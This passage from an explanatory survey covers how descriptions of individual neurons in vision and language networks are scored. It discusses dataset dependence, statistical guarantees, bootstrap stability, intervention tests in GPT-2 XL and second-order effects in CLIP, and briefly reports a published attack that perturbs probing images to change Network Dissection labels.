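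Oikarinen and colleagues made the same change to the concept bottleneck model for birds. In their table, cosine's result on the known-concept test fell from 0.90 to 0.04 (the text gives 0.99 and 0.01), and no other metric's result changed. They recommend correlation over cosine for this reason. Hidden neurons can have quite different average activations, so the problem could easily arise in practice.

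The ranking on known concepts is less certain than the label test results. It comes mostly from output neurons, along with attribute detectors trained for the purpose, and Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden neurons may differ systematically. Four of the ten settings also use the same ImageNet transformer, so the averages weight that network heavily. The failures on rare concepts are better established because they follow from the formulas and don't depend on the network.

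Neither kind of test shows whether a score measured on one set of images would hold on another. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls NeuronEval a good starting point but notes that it lacks a rigorous theory. The paper treats finding a description as the reverse of training a classifier, with the neuron fixed and the concept to be found. This lets it bound how far the similarity on the probing images can differ from the similarity on new ones. It also proposes a procedure that returns a set of plausible concepts, rather than a single one, with a statistical guarantee. The bound applies to any list of concepts but ignores relations between them, such as the fact that every Dalmatian is a dog.

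## Limits that all these scores share

Correlation and AUPRC pass NeuronEval's label tests, but like every other score they compare a description with a neuron's activations on one set of images. The same description of the same neuron can score very differently on another set. Even a description that perfectly predicts the neuron's activations doesn't explain what the neuron contributes to the network's output.

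### One neuron, three apparent meanings

The original demonstration that a neuron's description depends on the inputs comes from a language model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Any one of these collections would have supported a confident description of the neuron.

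Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten strongly activating sentences. Two annotators both found at least one pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. But they also found patterns for 82% of random directions (arbitrary mixtures of the neurons). A clear theme among the strongest inputs is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

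Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space, so its most extreme sentences differ from those of other collections. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Finally, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

For 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token's frequency rose steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections, or fell steadily in all four. This would almost never happen by chance. But the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly are a poor way to find such patterns, because they usually have other things in common too.

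### Different photographs, different labels

Image networks have the same problem. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on one scene network, using two parts of Broden, ADE20K and Pascal, as separate probing datasets. About half of the 123 neurons they labelled got very different labels. Here are four of the neurons, with the IoU of each label:

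| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |

Of these pairs, only "runway" and "airplane" are easy to reconcile, because the two often appear together. A neuron could respond to both pool tables and horses, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a label from one dataset usually scored below Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 on the other. They suspect this is because the datasets contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's.

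They recommend probing images that resemble the network's training data, which is a sensible default but isn't always enough. INVERT used ImageNet photographs for an ImageNet network and still missed that one neuron responded to Chinese text.

Someone can also change a label on purpose. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) reports an attack on Network Dissection that altered 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images, or 4%, without changing the network. One unit's label went from "bus" to "bed", with an IoU of 0.17. The alterations were only about 3 steps on the 256-step scale of pixel values. The IoU was correct for the altered images, so a high score alone does not rule out such an attack.

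### Scoring on fresh images

Oikarinen and colleagues say that the images used to evaluate a description should be separate from those used to find it. Otherwise the search inflates the score, as with SIEVE's Activation Rate, and a longer list of candidates inflates it more. Suppose a neuron has 15 strongly activating images, and a list contains 1,000 words unrelated to the neuron, each with a 10% chance of fitting any given image. On average, about two of these words will fit at least six of the 15 images. Such a word would have a recall of 40% or more on the images used in the search, but only about 10% on new ones.

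Setting aside part of the probing dataset solves this problem but not the one in the table above. A random split leaves dogs about equally rare in both halves of ADE20K, so it can't show how well a label would do on Pascal. Testing that requires images from another source, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

### What a sample can guarantee

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng calculate how far a score on the probing images can be from the score on all images of the same kind. They call a description faithful if it is highly similar to the neuron over all those images, and stable if the method returns the same description when the probing dataset changes.

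The guarantee of faithfulness assumes that the list of candidate descriptions is finite and that the probing images are independent random draws from the population. Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured score is within a margin r of its true score. If the method picks the candidate with the highest measured score, that candidate's true score is then at most 2r below the highest true score on the list.

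For several measures, the margin has a simple form. With N candidates,

r = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2m) )

where m is the number of images that effectively count. For accuracy, that is all n probing images. For recall, precision and IoU, it is the number in the measure's denominator. For AUC, it is n × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of images that show the concept. (The paper uses the names recall and precision the other way round from NeuronEval, whose convention applies here.)

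Take 1,000 candidates, a δ of 5%, and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The neuron counts as active on 5% of them, and the concept is a class with 50 photographs. The logarithm is ln(40,000) = 10.6, and the formula gives:

| Measure | Images that count | Margin | Images needed for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50,000 | 0.01 | 2,100 |
| Recall | 2,500 | 0.05 | 42,000 |
| IoU | about 2,500 | 0.05 | 42,000 |
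| Precision | 50 | 0.33 | 2.1 million |
| AUC | about 50 | 0.33 | 2.1 million |

An AUC of 0.95 in this case guarantees only that the true value is above 0.62. The margin for IoU is smaller but no more useful. With 2,500 active images and only 50 images of the class, even the right label has an IoU of at most 0.02, which is less than the margin. Accuracy has the smallest margin, but that is of little use because accuracy was one of the measures that failed NeuronEval's tests.

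The guarantee depends much less on the number of candidates than on the number of images. Going from 1,000 candidate words to 20,000 raises the number of images needed by only 28%. The guarantee could even cover short free text. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 3 × 10²¹ five-word strings, and covering all of them takes five times as many images as covering 1,000 candidates. Scoring a single finished description on fresh images needs the fewest images, because the number of candidates, N, is then 1. For accuracy, 740 images are enough for a margin of 0.05, compared with 2,100 when the same images are also used to choose among 1,000 candidates.

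Yan and colleagues tested the theory on simulated neurons with known true scores. As the formula predicts, the error roughly halved when the number of images quadrupled. For a concept present in 0.1% of images, AUC and precision converged much more slowly than IoU and recall. The guarantees can be too pessimistic. On the output neurons of a real ResNet-50, errors in AUC were much smaller than in the simulation, probably because these neurons separate their classes well.

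They couldn't derive a simple formula for correlation or AUPRC, the two measures with the strongest support from NeuronEval. They have only experiments for these two, in which the error shrank at about the same rate.

The guarantee behind these scores holds only if the images are drawn at random from one population. Pascal's images aren't a random sample from the population behind ADE20K, so the guarantee doesn't apply when a description from one dataset is used on the other. The guarantee also assumes that the concept vector is correct. If SigLIP supplies that vector and confuses two kinds of beetle, adding images will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

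### Running the method a hundred times

To measure stability, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular sample:

1. Draw images from the probing dataset at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the description method on this dataset and note its answer.
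3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each description comes up.
4. Starting with the most frequent description, add descriptions to a set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

Yan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability that the resulting set contains the right description. The bound requires the right description to be among the candidates and to have a true score higher than every other candidate's by some gap Δ.

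The limit is useful only if Δ is fairly large. With accuracy as the measure, 1,000 candidates, 50,000 images and a gap of 0.02, a single run has at most a 9% chance of picking the wrong description. With a gap of 0.01, the formula gives a value above 1, so it provides no guarantee. Near-synonyms such as "cup" and "coffee mug" may have almost no gap.

The derivation also treats the runs as independent, but they all use the same probing dataset. If that dataset is misleading, most of the runs will be wrong in the same way. The paper prints the formula for the probability in two different forms, so the stated probability seems less reliable than the counts.

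The counts do reveal a lot of instability. The table shows how often the most frequent description came up, and how many descriptions it took to cover 90% of the runs, averaged over neurons:

| Network | Top description, CLIP-Dissect | Top description, Network Dissection | Descriptions needed, CLIP-Dissect | Descriptions needed, Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
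| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.6 | 7.0 |

Network Dissection is the more stable method on two of the networks but by far the less stable on ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, where its most common label for a neuron appeared in little more than a quarter of the runs. Benchmarks that score only one run per neuron do not measure this variation.

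A highly stable description can still be wrong. For example, a method that described every neuron as "depictions" would be perfectly stable. Resampling also can't add anything the original dataset lacks, so it would not have exposed the watermark neuron if the dataset had no images of Chinese text.

Some methods are much easier to rerun than others. For CLIP-Dissect with Broden's 1,198 concepts, 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the network has to process each image just once. With 20,000 words, 100 runs more than doubled the computing time. MAIA would have to repeat its experiments in every run. Describing 100 ResNet-50 neurons with MAIA in the crowd-rating study cost $65, so 100 runs would cost $6,500.

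### Swapping activations in a language model

None of the scores so far measures what a neuron does to the output. Huang and colleagues tested this for the descriptions that GPT-4 had written of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Their test against inputs had given confident descriptions an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. The intervention test works like this:

1. Choose a task that depends on the described concept and that the model always gets right. For a neuron described as responding to years, the prompt could be "The year after 2000 is".
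2. Run this prompt and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run the prompt again with 2023 in place of 2000, but force the neuron to take the recorded activation.
4. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year for this task, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer. Huang and colleagues used tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places, which together cover about 27% of GPT-4's descriptions. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in this way, so they mostly swapped groups of neurons within a layer. They chose the groups at random, by the confidence of the match between GPT-4's description and the concept, or by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test inputs.

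Groups of neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions did no better than random groups on any task except numbers. For the other tasks, someone deciding which neurons to edit would have done about as well by picking them at random.

Groups of neurons chosen by their actual activations had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. This suggests that much of the failure came from inaccurate descriptions. A description that correctly predicts activations may therefore indicate fairly well which group of neurons matters, though not what any single neuron does. The comparison slightly favours the activation-based groups, because Huang and colleagues chose and tested them on the same inputs.

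A failed swap is also weaker evidence than a successful one. The neuron might matter for a different task, or other neurons might carry the same information. Huang and colleagues accept that a swap could succeed on some untried task, but argue that each failure makes this less likely.

### How CLIP's neurons reach the output

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied the same question in a vision network. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them in layers. It outputs a vector in a space that also contains vectors for texts. The neurons' direct contributions to this output are almost constant across images, so they carry very little information. The neurons mostly affect the output through attention heads in later layers, which collect information from the patches and pass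 it on.

Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured a neuron's second-order effect, the part of its contribution that goes through later attention heads and then straight to the output. For an image x, this is

φ(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) × aₕᵢ(x) × vₕ

where the sum runs over all patches i and later heads h. Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at a patch, aₕᵢ is the attention that a head gives to that patch, and vₕ is a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the image. A neuron can be highly active at a patch and still contribute almost nothing if the later heads ignore that patch. The images that activate a neuron most are therefore not always those where it affects the output most.

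Gandelsman and colleagues tested how much these effects matter by replacing them with their averages for all neurons in layer 9 at once. This lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages, which also affects every other route to the output, lowered it only to 52.3%. They attribute the smaller drop to self-repair, in which later parts of the network make up for the missing neurons. Switching a neuron off can therefore make it look less important than it is.

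Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of the images. The effect also pointed in roughly the same direction in CLIP's output space each time, so it can be described in words. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each direction by a weighted sum of text vectors from a large pool, such as the 30,000 most common English words. One neuron's top four words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". Another's were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", which fits images of both boats and cars.

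One test of these descriptions replaced every neuron's direction in a layer with its text-based approximation. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to its original level. This result gives the descriptions limited support, because a sum of enough texts can approximate almost any direction, whether or not the texts mean anything to a reader. A person would read only the first few of the 128 texts. The test also takes the size of each neuron's effect from the real image, so it can't show whether the texts predict when the neuron acts.

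A better check used the texts to fool CLIP. To get dogs mistaken for deer, for example, the program found neurons that push the output towards one class or the other and collected the leading words in their descriptions. A language model worked these words into prompts for an image generator. If the descriptions were meaningless, the added objects should not affect the classification. These are the average numbers of images, out of 100, that CLIP misclassified:

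| Pictured object → wrong class | Random neurons | Words similar to the class difference | Descriptions from indirect effects | Descriptions from second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

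Most of the images failed to fool CLIP, but the second-order descriptions did best on all five tasks, so they do contain information about what pushes CLIP towards a wrong answer. Because each task combined words from 100 neurons, the result supports the descriptions as a group but can't be used to score a single neuron.

The approach depends on CLIP's shared space for images and texts, which an ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't have. For language models, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two scores. One tests whether the description fits the inputs that activate a feature. The other tests whether it fits the change in the model's output when the feature is forced to a high activation. *FADE* (2025) also combines both kinds of measure.

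### Why score the input side at all

NeuronEval covers only input-based descriptions, which can be accurate even if the neuron has no effect on the network's output. Judging such a description by that effect would mark a true statement about the neuron as false.

Output tests also have trouble with redundancy. If two neurons both detect snow and either is enough for the network to recognise a ski resort, removing one changes nothing, even though "snow" is still the right description of both. The neurons in CLIP also have almost no direct effect on the output, and an edge detector in an early layer can influence the output only through many later layers. The edge detector may have no consistent effect that anyone could put into words, but researchers can still test whether "diagonal edges" predicts when it activates.

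An auditor needs an accurate input-based description to find out whether a network has learned to detect faces, but that description isn't enough to predict what the network will do if someone deletes the neuron.
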